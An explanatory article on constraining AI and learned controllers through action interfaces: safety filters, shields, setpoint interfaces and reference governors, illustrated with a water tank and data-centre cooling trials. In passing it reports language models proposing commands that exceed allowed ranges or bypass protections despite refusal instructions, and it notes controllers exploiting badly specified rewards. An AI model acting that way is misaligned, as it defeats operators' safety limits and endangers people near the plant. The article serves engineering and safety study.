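# How an AI controller can be limited to safe commands, and where the limits fail

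## Restricting commands instead of trusting the controller

A control system steers a process by repeatedly measuring it and acting on it. A thermostat reads a room's temperature and switches a boiler, and an autopilot reads an aircraft's speed and attitude and moves its control surfaces. The part that chooses the actions, the controller, used to be a formula or a relay circuit that an engineer could check completely. Today it can be a neural network trained by trial and error, or a language model that takes a description of the situation and generates the next step, and no engineer can check either of these completely. Someone who wants to use such a controller to run a pump, a robot or a computer network can train and test it until its decisions seem good enough. Or they can build the link between the controller and the process so that only safe commands get through, whatever the controller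 outputs.

Engineers were restricting controllers' commands long before machine learning. This approach supports a stronger safety claim than testing can, because it covers every possible controller, including a malicious one. But the claim depends on several conditions and may not hold if any of them fails.

### The control loop and a water tank

The *controller* is the learned or reasoning system that chooses commands, such as a trained policy or a language model. The *plant* is the physical or software system the commands act on. At each step, sensors measure the plant's state, meaning the quantities that determine how it will behave next. The controller chooses a command, actuators such as pumps and motors carry it out, and the plant moves to a new state. Disturbances, meaning outside influences the controller does not choose, also affect the plant. A mistake at one step can affect later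 steps. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe the same cycle in robots and point out that a failure can leave the robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue.

A water tank shows all the parts. Its base area is 1 square metre. Every 10 seconds the controller issues one command, the pump inflow u, which can be anything from 0 to 20 litres per second. The disturbance is the demand d, the water that users draw off, which varies between 4 and 8 litres per second. The state is the level h, and it has to stay between 1.0 and 3.0 metres. One litre per second over 10 seconds makes 10 litres, and 10 litres on this base add 0.01 metre of depth, so

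next level = h + 0.01(u − d),

where d is the average demand over the 10 seconds. This equation is the tank's *plant model*, the rule that predicts what a command will do. The range from 4 to 8 is its *disturbance bound*, the stated range of outside influences and model errors that a safety guarantee allows for.

A person has little time to step in if the controller mismanages the tank. Suppose the level starts at 2.0 metres. When demand is at its lowest, a controller that turns the pump up fully and leaves it there raises the level past 3.0 metres in just over a minute. When demand is at its highest, a controller that shuts the pump off lets the level fall below 1.0 metre in a little over two minutes.

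### Safety in the judgement or in the commands

According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), most research on safe reinforcement learning (training a controller by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good outcomes) tries to teach the controller to choose safe actions. In the simplest version, the designer subtracts points from the reward whenever something unsafe happens. A tank controller might lose 100 points each time the level leaves its band, and after enough floods it would learn to avoid them. The paper explains that this doesn't guarantee safety, because the designer may specify the reward badly and leave a gap that the controller learns to exploit, and even a controller with a correct reward can fail in situations unlike those it trained on. It can also be plainly unsafe during training, especially early on. An advantage of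 the method is that nobody needs to write a model of the plant, since the controller learns the dangers from experience. It may be a sensible choice where an unsafe action does no great damage.

Designers can also restrict the *action interface*, the set of commands a controller can issue and the fixed code that turns each into actuator inputs. When the tank stands at 2.9 metres, a command of 20 litres per second would bring the level to at least 3.02 metres even at the highest demand. The interface can exclude that command, or it can accept it and send the pump a smaller one. An interface that does the latter contains a *safety filter*, a module after the controller that passes safe commands and alters or replaces unsafe ones. Some designs add a *fallback controller*, a simple verified controller that takes over when no acceptable command arrives. With any of these in place, the AI system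 has no command that would flood the building, even if it is pursuing that outcome.

### The form of the guarantee

The *safe set* contains the states from which some permitted command can keep the plant from harm indefinitely, under every disturbance allowed for. It can be smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge to avoid every state from which the fall is already inevitable. The *permitted commands* are those that, in the current state, keep the plant in the safe set under every disturbance allowed for. At 2.9 metres, the tank's permitted commands run from 0 to 14 litres per second, because a command of 14 with demand at its lowest, 4, raises the level to exactly 3.0 metres.

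The guarantee then holds for every controller. If the plant starts in the safe set and only permitted commands reach the actuators, the plant stays there at every later step.

Suppose the plant is in the safe set now. By the definition of that set, at least one permitted command exists. Whichever permitted command the controller picks, the next state is also in the safe set, by the definition of a permitted command. The same reasoning applies to each later step, so the plant stays in the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues base their whole framework on an induction of this kind. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chooses among permitted commands, so it applies equally to a well-trained policy, a random number generator and an attacker.

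Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the approach with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. The interface lets the fast program rearrange the items in the list but not add, delete or change them. When it finishes, a short verified routine checks that the list is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program runs past its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct for every possible fast program, and Sha notes that a person could take the fast program's place without weakening the proof.

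For a plant, the guarantee needs five things to be true.

- The plant model is right. The tank's base really measures 1 square metre, and demand really stays between 4 and 8 litres per second.
- The measurements are right, within a stated error. A gauge that sticks at 2.0 metres makes every command look safe.
- The timing is right. A command that stays in force for a minute moves the level six times as far as the model predicts for ten seconds.
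- The actuators work. A pump that jams open delivers 20 litres per second no matter what the interface sends it.
- The definition of harm is right. A level between 1.0 and 3.0 metres is little comfort if the water is contaminated.

The restrictions can stop working once the plant does something its model excludes. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their restrictions by solving a game between the system and its environment. They count any plant behaviour outside the model as a win for the system, since the system only has to work in environments that match the model. In their worked example, that win is permanent, so every action is permitted from then on. Hardware faults can cause such behaviour. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change a plant's dynamics so much that a safety design for the undamaged plant no longer works.

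Accident records suggest that the definition of harm deserves just as much suspicion. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) study a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses. They observe that coding errors rarely cause computer-related accidents. Most come from requirements that omit a case or mishandle a state of the system or its environment. Even a correct proof that the system met those requirements would not have prevented these accidents.

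All five conditions assume that the controller has no other route to the actuators. Sha lists this first among the properties to verify, requiring that faults in the unverified component cannot corrupt the simple component or the software that connects the components.

### From interlocks to language models

Railways restricted what human controllers could do long before there were AI controllers. A signalman at a junction could set the points for one train and signal another to cross its path. In 1856 John Saxby patented a mechanism that interlocked points and signals, so that the levers for conflicting movements blocked one another. The signalman still ran the junction, but he could no longer use the levers to put two trains on a collision course.

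Other industries adopted interlocks, and the Therac-25 became the standard warning about removing them. Its predecessors used software to make manual operation more convenient. Computing Cases' *System Safety* recounts that the Therac-25's designers removed many of the hardware interlocks and left safe operation almost entirely to the software. Leveson and Turner count six known overdose accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. Canadian nuclear regulation, by contrast, requires a power station's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems, a rule cited in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*.

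An interlock embodies somebody's list of forbidden combinations. In the 1980s control theorists learned to compute the list from a model. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), describe a plant as a generator of events: a machine starts, finishes a part, breaks down. Some events are controllable, which means that a supervisor can disable them. Others, such as the breakdown, are uncontrollable, and the supervisor has to live with them. A requirement is enforceable only if no uncontrollable event can carry the plant outside it. When a requirement fails this test, the theory finds the largest part of it that passes, and so yields the supervisor that forbids as little as possible. (That largest part can turn out to be empty.)

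Their example puts a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms with one-way doors, some for the cat and some for the mouse. The supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's, but it doesn't tell either animal where to go. It must keep the animals out of the same room and make sure that both can always get home. The computed solution lets either animal leave first. If the cat leaves its room, the mouse's door shuts and the cat may enter every room except the mouse's. If the mouse leaves, the cat stays locked in and the mouse may visit only the rooms from which it can return.

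A different problem in industrial software was how to replace a controller while the plant was running. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) report in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* that factories kept outdated programs because a faulty upgrade could stop production. Their Simplex architecture puts a trusted safety unit between the new software and everything else. In a demonstration, they balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples without constant correction, and invited the audience to rewrite the control program and add any bug they liked. By their account, the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

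Sha generalised the design in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, summarises it as a switch between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Sha's switching rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and give the rest the benefit of the doubt. He finds the same pattern in the Boeing 777. Its sophisticated flight software should stay within the conditions that a simpler controller, based on the older 747's, can stabilise.

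Alshiekh and colleagues brought this line of work to reinforcement learning. Their *shield* is a module that a program computes from a formal safety rule and a plant model. It can either give the learner a list of safe actions before each choice or correct unsafe choices afterwards. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot water tank with an inlet valve that must hold its position for three seconds after each switch. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres while nothing flows out. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made shields easier to build. A single call in an ordinary training script generates the formal model from a simulated grid world, and the user never has to read it. This works because the simulation's program already contains the rules of its world, whereas a physical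 tank has no such program.

Language models are the latest kind of controller. Gao and colleagues describe robots in which a language model selects among skills the robot can already execute, and others in which a vision-language model outputs the robot's actions directly. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, find that designers mostly use the language model as a slow supervisor. It adjusts goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, its output passes through safety filters, and a conventional controller handles the fast control. They call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs for such systems the field's central open problem.

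### Why a guarantee for every controller is worth having

Du and Chan sketch what a stability proof would require, and they assume a limit on how often the language model's error exceeds any given size. Nobody knows how to establish such a limit for a system that can answer the same prompt in different ways and whose inner workings nobody can read. The guarantee for permitted commands doesn't need such a limit, because it holds even if the controller makes the worst permitted choice at every step. Hospitals rely on similar reasoning when they let patients press the button on a morphine pump after surgery. The pump has to be safe even though the patient is, as Sha remarks, a component that no one can verify.

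The other reason to restrict commands is that the controller may be replaced. An operator may swap one language model for its successor within months, and evidence about the old model's judgement is of little use in assessing the new one's. Sha and colleagues described a similar problem in systems that run several copies of a program and follow the majority. Upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect, however good the upgrade, while upgrading a majority lets a single bug bring down the system. A safety proof that does not depend on the controller still holds after a swap, provided that the plant and the interface stay the same.

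Proving safety may also take less computation when commands are restricted than when the controller itself must be verified. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the computation needed to build a shield depends on the safety rule and a coarse model of the plant, and a tank is far simpler than the network that runs it. Assurance then depends on understanding the plant, which engineers can at least measure and describe with equations. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the method cannot be used without an adequate model of the plant. The guarantee also does not cover quality of service, so a controller that swings the tank level between 1.0 and 3.0 metres all day still satisfies it.

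## Fixed command lists, typed parameters and setpoints

The simplest action interface accepts only commands that its designer listed in advance, and the list stays the same whatever the plant is doing. It needs no sensors or predictions, and an engineer can check it by reading it. It rules out some kinds of harm completely, but it cannot keep the water tank within its limits if the commands set the pump's inflow. It can if the controller instead chooses a target level and a conventional feedback loop runs the pump.

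### What a fixed vocabulary rules out

The simplest command vocabulary is a list of named actions, such as "open the inlet valve" or "stop the pump". The controller cannot take an action through the interface unless it is on the list. Some operators allow no commands at all. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the data-centre company Aligned is introducing AI agents as a read-only layer. The agents read measurements from the power and building systems, look for early signs of faults and answer operators' questions in ordinary language. They can still give bad advice, so safety depends on the people who act on it.

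A command can also carry a number. The interface declares the number's type and range, say 0 to 20 litres per second, and rejects everything else. A program can easily compare a number with two limits, but a language model may fail to. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, had a small language model, Mistral 7B, translate operators' requests into changes for industrial controllers. The model received the allowed ranges, and 35 of the requests asked for a value outside them. It proposed an action for 30 of these, and for 7 even when instructed to refuse. A range check rejects all such values, however the request is worded. Another 87 requests asked the model to bypass a protection, and it proposed an action for 66 of them even with the instruction to refuse. The model cannot issue a command to switch off a protection if the interface doesn't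 include one.

Designers often add limits that depend on earlier commands. A limit on step size keeps each new value within a set distance of the last one, which protects pumps and pipes from sudden jolts. A limit on cumulative change caps the total over a period. For example, a morphine pump can withhold another dose once the total for the past few hours reaches a ceiling. Enforcing these limits takes a little memory but no measurements of the plant.

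### Why no list of inflows is safe for the tank

When the tank level is 3.0 metres, the inflow must be at most 4 litres per second to be safe, because demand may be as low as 4. At 1.0 metre, the inflow must be at least 8, because demand may be as high as 8. So no single inflow is safe at every level in the safe set.

This rules out every list of inflows. A fixed list of direct commands protects the plant from every controller only if each command is safe in every state of the safe set that the plant can reach. If a command is unsafe in one of those states, a controller can wait for that state and then issue the command, and some disturbance within the bound will carry the plant out of the safe set.

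Even if the tank starts at a comfortable level, the list doesn't keep it within its limits, because a controller can repeat one command indefinitely. An inflow above 4 eventually raises the level past 3.0 metres if demand stays at 4, and an inflow of 4 or less eventually lets it fall below 1.0 metre if demand stays at 8. Even an inflow of 6, the midpoint of the demand range, can raise the level from 2.0 to 3.0 metres in 500 seconds, and the next command takes it over the limit.

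A limit on step size only delays this. Suppose the pump starts at 6 litres per second with the tank at 2.0 metres, demand is 4 litres per second, and each command can raise the inflow by at most 1 litre per second. A controller that raises it by the full amount each time takes the level past 3.0 metres after 12 commands, or two minutes, compared with 70 seconds when the pump can jump straight to 20 litres per second.

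A cumulative limit comes closer to working. If demand were always exactly 6 litres per second, the interface could add up u − 6 over all commands so far. Starting from 2.0 metres, the level would be 2.0 plus 0.01 times that total, so keeping the total between −100 and 100 would keep the level within its band. The total is in effect an estimate of the level made without a gauge. But real demand can differ from 6 by as much as 2 litres per second, so each command can add as much as 0.02 metre of error. After 50 commands the error can reach a full metre, and limiting the total no longer ensures that the level stays within its band. Cumulative limits suit systems where harm depends almost entirely on the commanded total, as it roughly does with a drug dose.

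Taukoor and colleagues prove a similar result for anything that judges a command by its text. Let σ(c, s) be the correct verdict, allow or deny, on command c in machine state s. Safety is *text-identifiable* if σ(c, s₁) = σ(c, s₂) for every command c and all states s₁ and s₂. If it isn't, some command needs opposite verdicts in two states, and a judge that sees only the command and always gives it the same verdict is wrong in one of them. Choosing verdicts at random does no better on average, because a judge that gives the first state's verdict with probability q gives the second state's with probability 1 − q, so the expected number of correct answers is q + (1 − q) = 1 out of 2.

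A fixed list is a judge of this kind because it allows the same commands in every state. It can avoid dangerous mistakes by leaving out every command that is ever unsafe, but then it also refuses those commands when they would be harmless. Every command for the tank is unsafe in some state, so this rule would leave the list empty.

Taukoor and colleagues tested language models on 15 pairs of cases from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair combines one command with two machine states, one in which the command is safe and one in which it is unsafe. "Open inlet valve for filling" is safe when the mixing tank is 50 percent full and unsafe at 96 percent. "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is safe only while nothing interrupts the light beam that guards the machine. Each of four models judged every case five times, and its most frequent answer counted. A model got credit for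 a pair only if it judged both states correctly.

Given only the command text, Mistral 7B allowed everything and the larger Mistral Small 24B denied everything. Neither could tell a safe case from an unsafe one, and both scored zero pairs. An ordinary accuracy score would still have ranked Mistral Small far higher, because 33 of the 50 cases from which the pairs came were unsafe, so always denying was right 33 times and always allowing was right 17 times. The other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, scored one pair each, and their answers to those identical prompts varied between repeats. Adding the written safety rules to the prompt made no reliable difference, because the rules refer to a machine state that the models still couldn't see.

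Adding the state made a difference. Of the 15 pairs, Mistral Small solved 13, Qwen 11, Mistral 7B 4 and Llama none. Llama still denied nearly everything. When the experimenters swapped the two states in each pair, the models correctly reversed both answers in 14, 11, 4 and 1 pairs respectively, so at least three of them were responding to the values. A short program that applied the rules directly solved all 15 pairs, but the same rules had supplied the expected answers, so this score confirms only that the information was sufficient.

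The test is small, its authors wrote most of the rules themselves, and all four models are modest by 2026 standards. A stronger model might well solve every pair when it has the state, but no improvement in the model can help without it, because the proof covers every possible judge. The same limit applies to filters that scan requests for harmful content. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 commands that the authors had labelled harmless.

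### Commanding a setpoint instead of an inflow

The vocabulary can stay fixed if each command has a different effect at each level. Let the controller choose a *setpoint* r, a target level in metres, and let a conventional feedback controller run the pump by the rule

u = 6 + 50(r − h),

with any result below 0 replaced by 0 and any result above 20 replaced by 20. This inner controller reads the gauge every 10 seconds and works out a new inflow, whether or not a new setpoint has arrived. Any setpoint from 1.04 to 2.96 metres keeps the tank within its limits, and so does any sequence of them, in any order.

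The proof needs only one step. Suppose the level h is between 1.0 and 3.0 metres, and suppose first that the rule's result lies within the pump's range. Putting it into the plant model gives

next level = (h + r)/2 + 0.01(6 − d).

The level moves halfway to the setpoint, and demand then shifts it by at most 0.02 metres either way. The highest possible next level is therefore (3.0 + 2.96)/2 + 0.02 = 3.0, and the lowest is (1.0 + 1.04)/2 − 0.02 = 1.0.

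If the rule gives a flow above 20, the pump delivers only 20. The level then ends up below the formula's value, so it cannot pass 3.0. It cannot fall below 1.0 either, because an inflow of 20 exceeds any demand and the level rises. If the rule gives a flow below 0, the pump stops. The level then ends up above the formula's value, so it stays above 1.0, and it stays below 3.0 because it falls as users draw water. The next level is therefore within the limits in every case, and the same argument applies to the following step, whatever setpoint the controller has chosen by then.

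At 3.0 metres, a setpoint of 2.96 gives an inflow of exactly 4, and at 1.0 metre, a setpoint of 1.04 gives exactly 8. No single inflow could satisfy both of these limits. A setpoint is a small feedback policy in which the inner controller supplies the measurement that a fixed list of inflows lacks.

Limiting the controller to setpoints takes away little of its control over the inflow. Given the level and the rule, it can calculate the setpoint that produces a particular inflow. The table compares the inflows it can obtain this way with all the safe inflows.

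| Level | Safe inflows (litres per second) | Inflows obtainable through a setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| 2.9 m | 0 to 14 | 0 to 9 |
| 2.8 m | 0 to 20 | 0 to 14 |
| 2.0 m | 0 to 20 | 0 to 20 |
| 1.1 m | 0 to 20 | 3 to 20 |
| 1.0 m | 8 to 20 | 8 to 20 |

The controller keeps full command of the pump over most of the band, but near the limits it changes the level more slowly. With demand steady at 6, a controller that could pick any safe inflow would raise the tank level from 2.0 to 2.95 metres in 70 seconds, while one that can only choose setpoints takes 100. No setpoint can empty the tank for cleaning, so somebody has to do that outside the interface.

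### Reference governors

The tank proof relies on an inner loop that approaches its setpoint without overshooting, but many loops do overshoot. A more aggressive rule for the same pump, u = 6 + 150(r − h), holds the level within about 1.3 centimetres of the setpoint under steady demand, compared with 4 centimetres for the gentler rule. But it can overshoot. If the tank is at 2.87 metres, the setpoint is 2.96 metres and demand is 4 litres per second, the rule sets the inflow to 19.5 litres per second and the next level is 3.025 metres.

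The setpoint of 2.96 isn't dangerous in itself. If the level is already between 2.92 and 3.0 metres, the aggressive rule keeps it there for as long as the setpoint stays put. The danger lies in approaching from further away. The designer could shrink the fixed range to between 1.04 and 2.93 metres, which is safe from every level in the band. Or the designer could keep the full range and add a *reference governor*, a module that adjusts each requested setpoint before the inner controller receives it. (Control engineers call a setpoint a reference.)

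*Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) describes the classical form. The governor remembers the last setpoint it passed on, g, and receives a new request, r. It considers the points on the line between them,

new setpoint = g + κ(r − g), with κ between 0 and 1.

A reference governor moves the setpoint a fraction κ of the way from its old value to the requested one, so κ = 0 keeps the old setpoint and κ = 1 applies the request unchanged. For each candidate setpoint, it predicts how the closed loop would respond if that setpoint stayed constant from now on. It then picks the largest κ for which the predicted response stays within every limit.

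In the tank, suppose the level and the setpoint are both 2.0 metres and the controller sends a new setpoint of 2.96. A governor that allows for every demand between 4 and 8 passes on 2.933, so κ is about 0.97. By the time the level reaches 2.92, the governor can pass on the full 2.96.

The governor can always keep the previous setpoint (κ = 0). It chose that setpoint because holding it indefinitely was safe, and holding it remains safe one step later. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) uses this argument to prove that the limits hold at all times, provided they hold for the starting state and the first setpoint. Under further assumptions, the governor also passes a constant request through unchanged after finitely many steps. Like the guarantee for permitted commands, the proof holds whoever sends the requests.

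The method appeals to industry because it leaves the existing controller in place. *Explicit Reference Governor for Continuous Time Nonlinear Systems Subject to Convex Constraints* (2014) contrasts it with methods that require a plant to replace its control laws with an optimisation problem solved at every step. The paper's governor does not need to predict the plant's behaviour either. It limits how fast the setpoint moves so that a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that shrinks as the loop settles, stays below a ceiling. *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility* (2026) also controls how fast the setpoint moves, and it requires that the state in which the plant would come to rest obeys the limits.

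Predictions that allow for disturbances can take a lot of computation. According to *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor* (2025), a governor with a probabilistic guarantee may have to simulate thousands of disturbance scenarios, too many for a single processor core. The paper spreads the work over parallel hardware to make it fast enough for real-time use. The tank doesn't need so many simulations because its worst cases are the lowest and highest demand.

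*A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) distinguishes safety filters, which change the action before it reaches the plant, from reference governors, which change the target before it reaches the controller. The paper adds that most formal methods of either kind assume the plant's full state can be measured or accurately estimated.

### Tuning parameters and choosing skills

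Du and Chan write that a language model acting as a supervising controller may adjust more than targets, including controller gains, operating modes and the thresholds that trigger an action. The last accepted values stay in force until the next successful call, so a timeout doesn't change them. If a controller that commands setpoints stalls, the feedback loop keeps working, whereas one that commands inflows may stall with the pump at 20.

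Parameters that are safe separately may be unsafe in combination. In the tank rule, the number 50 is the *gain*, which determines how strongly the pump reacts to a gap between level and setpoint. For any gain K up to 100, the one-step proof holds as long as the setpoint is at least 2/K metres inside each limit. A gain of 50 requires a margin of 0.04 metres, and a gain of 25 requires 0.08. If the controller chooses a gain of 25 with a setpoint of 2.96 metres, which was safe at a gain of 50, the rule gives an inflow of 5 when the level is 3.0 metres. With demand at 4, the level then rises to 3.01 metres, which is above the upper limit.

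The designer therefore has to verify combinations of gain and setpoint. Gains from 25 to 100 with setpoints from 1.08 to 2.92 metres are safe in every combination and in any order, because the margin for the lowest gain covers all the others. Using that margin narrows the setpoint range by another 4 centimetres at each end. With a gain near zero, no setpoint is safe, because the rule then amounts to a constant inflow of 6.

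A controller can also choose among complete skills, such as a robot's routines for grasping an object or opening a drawer. In SayCan, a robot system that Du and Chan discuss, a language model proposes the next skill and a learned value function estimates whether the robot can carry it out now. Only skills that pass go to the robot. This check accounts for the current state, but it is not a proof because the value function is learned. Du and Chan find that guarantees weaken as the model moves closer to the fast control loop. When a model writes control code offline, engineers can verify the code completely before using it. They place RT-2, a model that outputs robot actions directly, at the other extreme, with essentially no formal guarantee.

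A list of skills is safe only if each skill is safe on its own and can also start safely wherever another one stops or is interrupted by the controller. "Hold the level at 2.5 metres" can start anywhere in the tank's band. "Pump at full rate for 30 seconds" can add 0.48 metre, so it is safe only from 2.52 metres or below. A skill like that needs a level check before it starts, and the list is then no longer fixed. Even if every skill is safe for the tank, some sequences of skills may cause kinds of harm that the level limits don't cover.

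### Data-centre cooling

Cooling plants suit setpoint interfaces because they already consist of many feedback loops with adjustable targets. In 2018 Google let an AI system control cooling in several of its data centres. An earlier version had only made recommendations, which operators found too laborious to carry out by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the new version, which read thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and chose among those that met the operators' safety constraints. The data centre's own control system then checked these actions against a separate set of constraints before carrying them out. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the conventional on-site rules would take over.

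The designers kept the system within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. Gamble and Gao report, using the company's own figures, that the improvement over the old controls grew from 12 to about 30 percent in nine months, and that they planned to widen the range later. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that an earlier claim of a 40 percent reduction from the recommendation system drew criticism because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it.

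*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-up in two commercial buildings, carried out with the building-controls company Trane, in much more technical detail. The agent chose twelve values every five minutes. Some were setpoints for existing feedback controllers, such as the temperature to which a chiller should cool its water, and others were switches for equipment. Each value could change only by a limited amount from the previous one, and the building's management system could still alter an action before passing it to the equipment.

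The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings. It was certain to satisfy the action constraints because its program excluded any action that broke one. For the sensor readings, it used neural networks trained on past data and discarded any action that they predicted would break a constraint. The designers accepted a small number of violations of the sensor constraints. Fixed vocabularies have much the same limit, because a program can enforce a setpoint's range by checking the number, but whether the water will be too warm in 15 minutes depends on the state of the plant.

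The agent and Trane's conventional controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site, and the agent used about 9 percent less energy at one and about 13 percent less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the trials as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling but notes that they were two field experiments, not a lasting deployment. It will not count Google's data centres without a public primary source showing that the controller used reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe their own algorithm as similar to the one used there.

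The constraints caused a good deal of trouble. Building managers could recognise a bad situation but had never had to write out every rule in advance. Some rules conflicted, so at certain moments the agent had no acceptable action. At other times the conventional controller took sensible actions that the agent's rules forbade. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to find and relax the unnecessary constraints. They also took some decisions away from the agent. Because a chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, the agent would have had to predict that far ahead to choose how many chillers to run, so a hand-written rule made that choice instead. The code that turned the agent's actions into equipment commands changed several times during the trials, and any proof about such an interface has to cover the version in use.

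Later systems have kept using setpoints in plants that are harder to control. In a press release, Phaidra (2026), the company behind the agents at Aligned, describes a learned agent that sends setpoints to the units distributing coolant among AI servers. A conventional feedback loop responds only after the coolant warms up, which causes a delay of three to five minutes. The agent monitors the servers' power draw and changes the setpoint before the heat arrives. Phaidra claims that this cut temperature overshoot by 75 to 80 percent compared with well-tuned conventional loops, and that the cloud company CoreWeave is extending the system through its liquid-cooled fleet. If Phaidra's figures are right, much of the delay in setpoint control comes from late information rather than from limiting the controller to setpoints.

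Other designers have dropped the inner loop. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let a trained controller set fan speeds and valve openings directly, which meant choosing 22 values in a room with 11 cooling units. They argue that separate local loops cannot coordinate many units well. They built safety into the reward, which fell as temperatures approached and passed their thresholds. In 2,000 hours of operation in a working data centre, the controller saved 14 to 21 percent of cooling energy and violated no safety constraint.

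That is a strong practical result, but the energy figures don't show that direct commands outperform setpoints, because the plants and baselines differ from those in the Trane trials. The safety record is evidence of good judgement under the conditions that occurred. If violations came at random at a steady rate, 2,000 hours without one would still be compatible with about one every 670 hours, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Few systems have even that much evidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes first running a new controller in "shadow mode", where it receives live data but its commands are only logged, and then giving it supervised control of non-critical equipment.

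## Working out which commands are safe in the current state

At 2.9 metres the tank can safely take 14 litres per second, but no setpoint in the fixed range produces more than 9. An interface can offer the whole safe range if it recalculates the permitted commands at every step from the measured state. This takes two lines of arithmetic for the tank, but it can take a large computation for a vehicle or a robot. The available methods differ in what the designer must supply and how large a plant they can handle.

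### Invariant sets and permitted commands

Write the plant model as x′ = f(x, u, d), where x is the current state, u the command, d the disturbance and x′ the next state. Let X be the set of states in which no harm has happened. A set C within X is *robustly invariant* if every state x in C has at least one command u such that f(x, u, d) lies in C for every disturbance d within the bound. The permitted commands in x are all the commands with that property:

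P(x) = {u : f(x, u, d) ∈ C for every d within the bound}.

The earlier induction proof requires only that every state in C has a permitted command and that every permitted command leads to another state in C. So a plant that starts in C never comes to harm, and the controller never runs out of permitted commands.

The proof works for small sets as well as large ones. The levels from 1.9 to 2.1 metres also form a robustly invariant set for the tank, but an interface built on it would waste most of the storage. Designers therefore look for the largest such set, which is the safe set. A largest one always exists (though it may be empty), because merging robustly invariant sets gives another. In each state, the command that kept the system inside the original set also keeps it inside the merged one.

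The definition requires one command that works for every disturbance, because the controller must choose a command before the disturbance is known. Suppose the tank's water level had to stay within a 3-centimetre band. For any given inflow, demand between 4 and 8 litres per second can put the next level anywhere in a 4-centimetre range, so no inflow is safe at any level and the safe set is empty. If the demand were known in advance, the controller could match the inflow to it and keep the level constant.

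With the real limits, the highest next level occurs when demand is 4 and the lowest when demand is 8. Keeping both within the band gives

- h + 0.01(u − 4) ≤ 3.0, so u ≤ 4 + 100(3.0 − h)
- h + 0.01(u − 8) ≥ 1.0, so u ≥ 8 − 100(h − 1.0).

Inside the band, the upper bound on inflow is never below 4, the lower bound is never above 8, and the upper bound always exceeds the lower. The pump's range of 0 to 20 therefore always contains a permitted inflow, so the entire band is robustly invariant. The upper bound restricts the pump only above 2.84 metres, and the lower bound only below 1.08 metres. Between those levels, the controller can choose any inflow in the pump's range.

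### Stopping distance

The tank's safe set is its whole band because the pump can halt a rise or a fall within one step. A vehicle has momentum, so its safe set is smaller than its set of harmless states, as with the car heading for the cliff. The vehicle's state consists of its speed v and its gap g to an obstacle ahead. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, which is 10 metres at 10 m/s and 40 metres at 20 m/s.

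At 10 m/s and 9 metres from the obstacle, the vehicle has not crashed, but even with full braking it will hit the obstacle at about 3.2 m/s. This state is therefore outside the safe set, which contains only the states with g ≥ v²/10, where g is the distance to the obstacle in metres and v is the speed in m/s.

If the controller chooses an acceleration every half second, it may choose only those that leave a gap at least as long as the stopping distance at its new speed. At 10 m/s, the permitted accelerations are as follows.

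| Gap | Permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 10 m | −5 only |
| 12.5 m | −5 to −2.4 |
| 15 m | −5 to 0 |
| 20 m | −5 to 4 |

A second safety rule can shrink the safe set further. For example, a bus that must not brake harder than 2.5 m/s², because standing passengers would fall, needs 20 metres to stop from 10 m/s.

### Deleting unsafe states round by round

A formula gives the safe set for the vehicle, but for most plants a program has to compute it. The standard method is *fixed-point iteration*. The designer supplies the plant model, the disturbance bound, the available commands and the set X of harmless states. The program starts with all of X and deletes every state from which no command is certain to keep the next state in the set. States that passed before may fail after these deletions, so the program repeats the check until it finds no more states to delete.

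At 10 m/s, the first round deletes every gap below 4.4 metres, since the vehicle would hit the obstacle within half a second even under full braking. The second round deletes gaps up to 7.5 metres, the third up to 9.4 and the fourth up to 10. Later rounds delete no more gaps at this speed.

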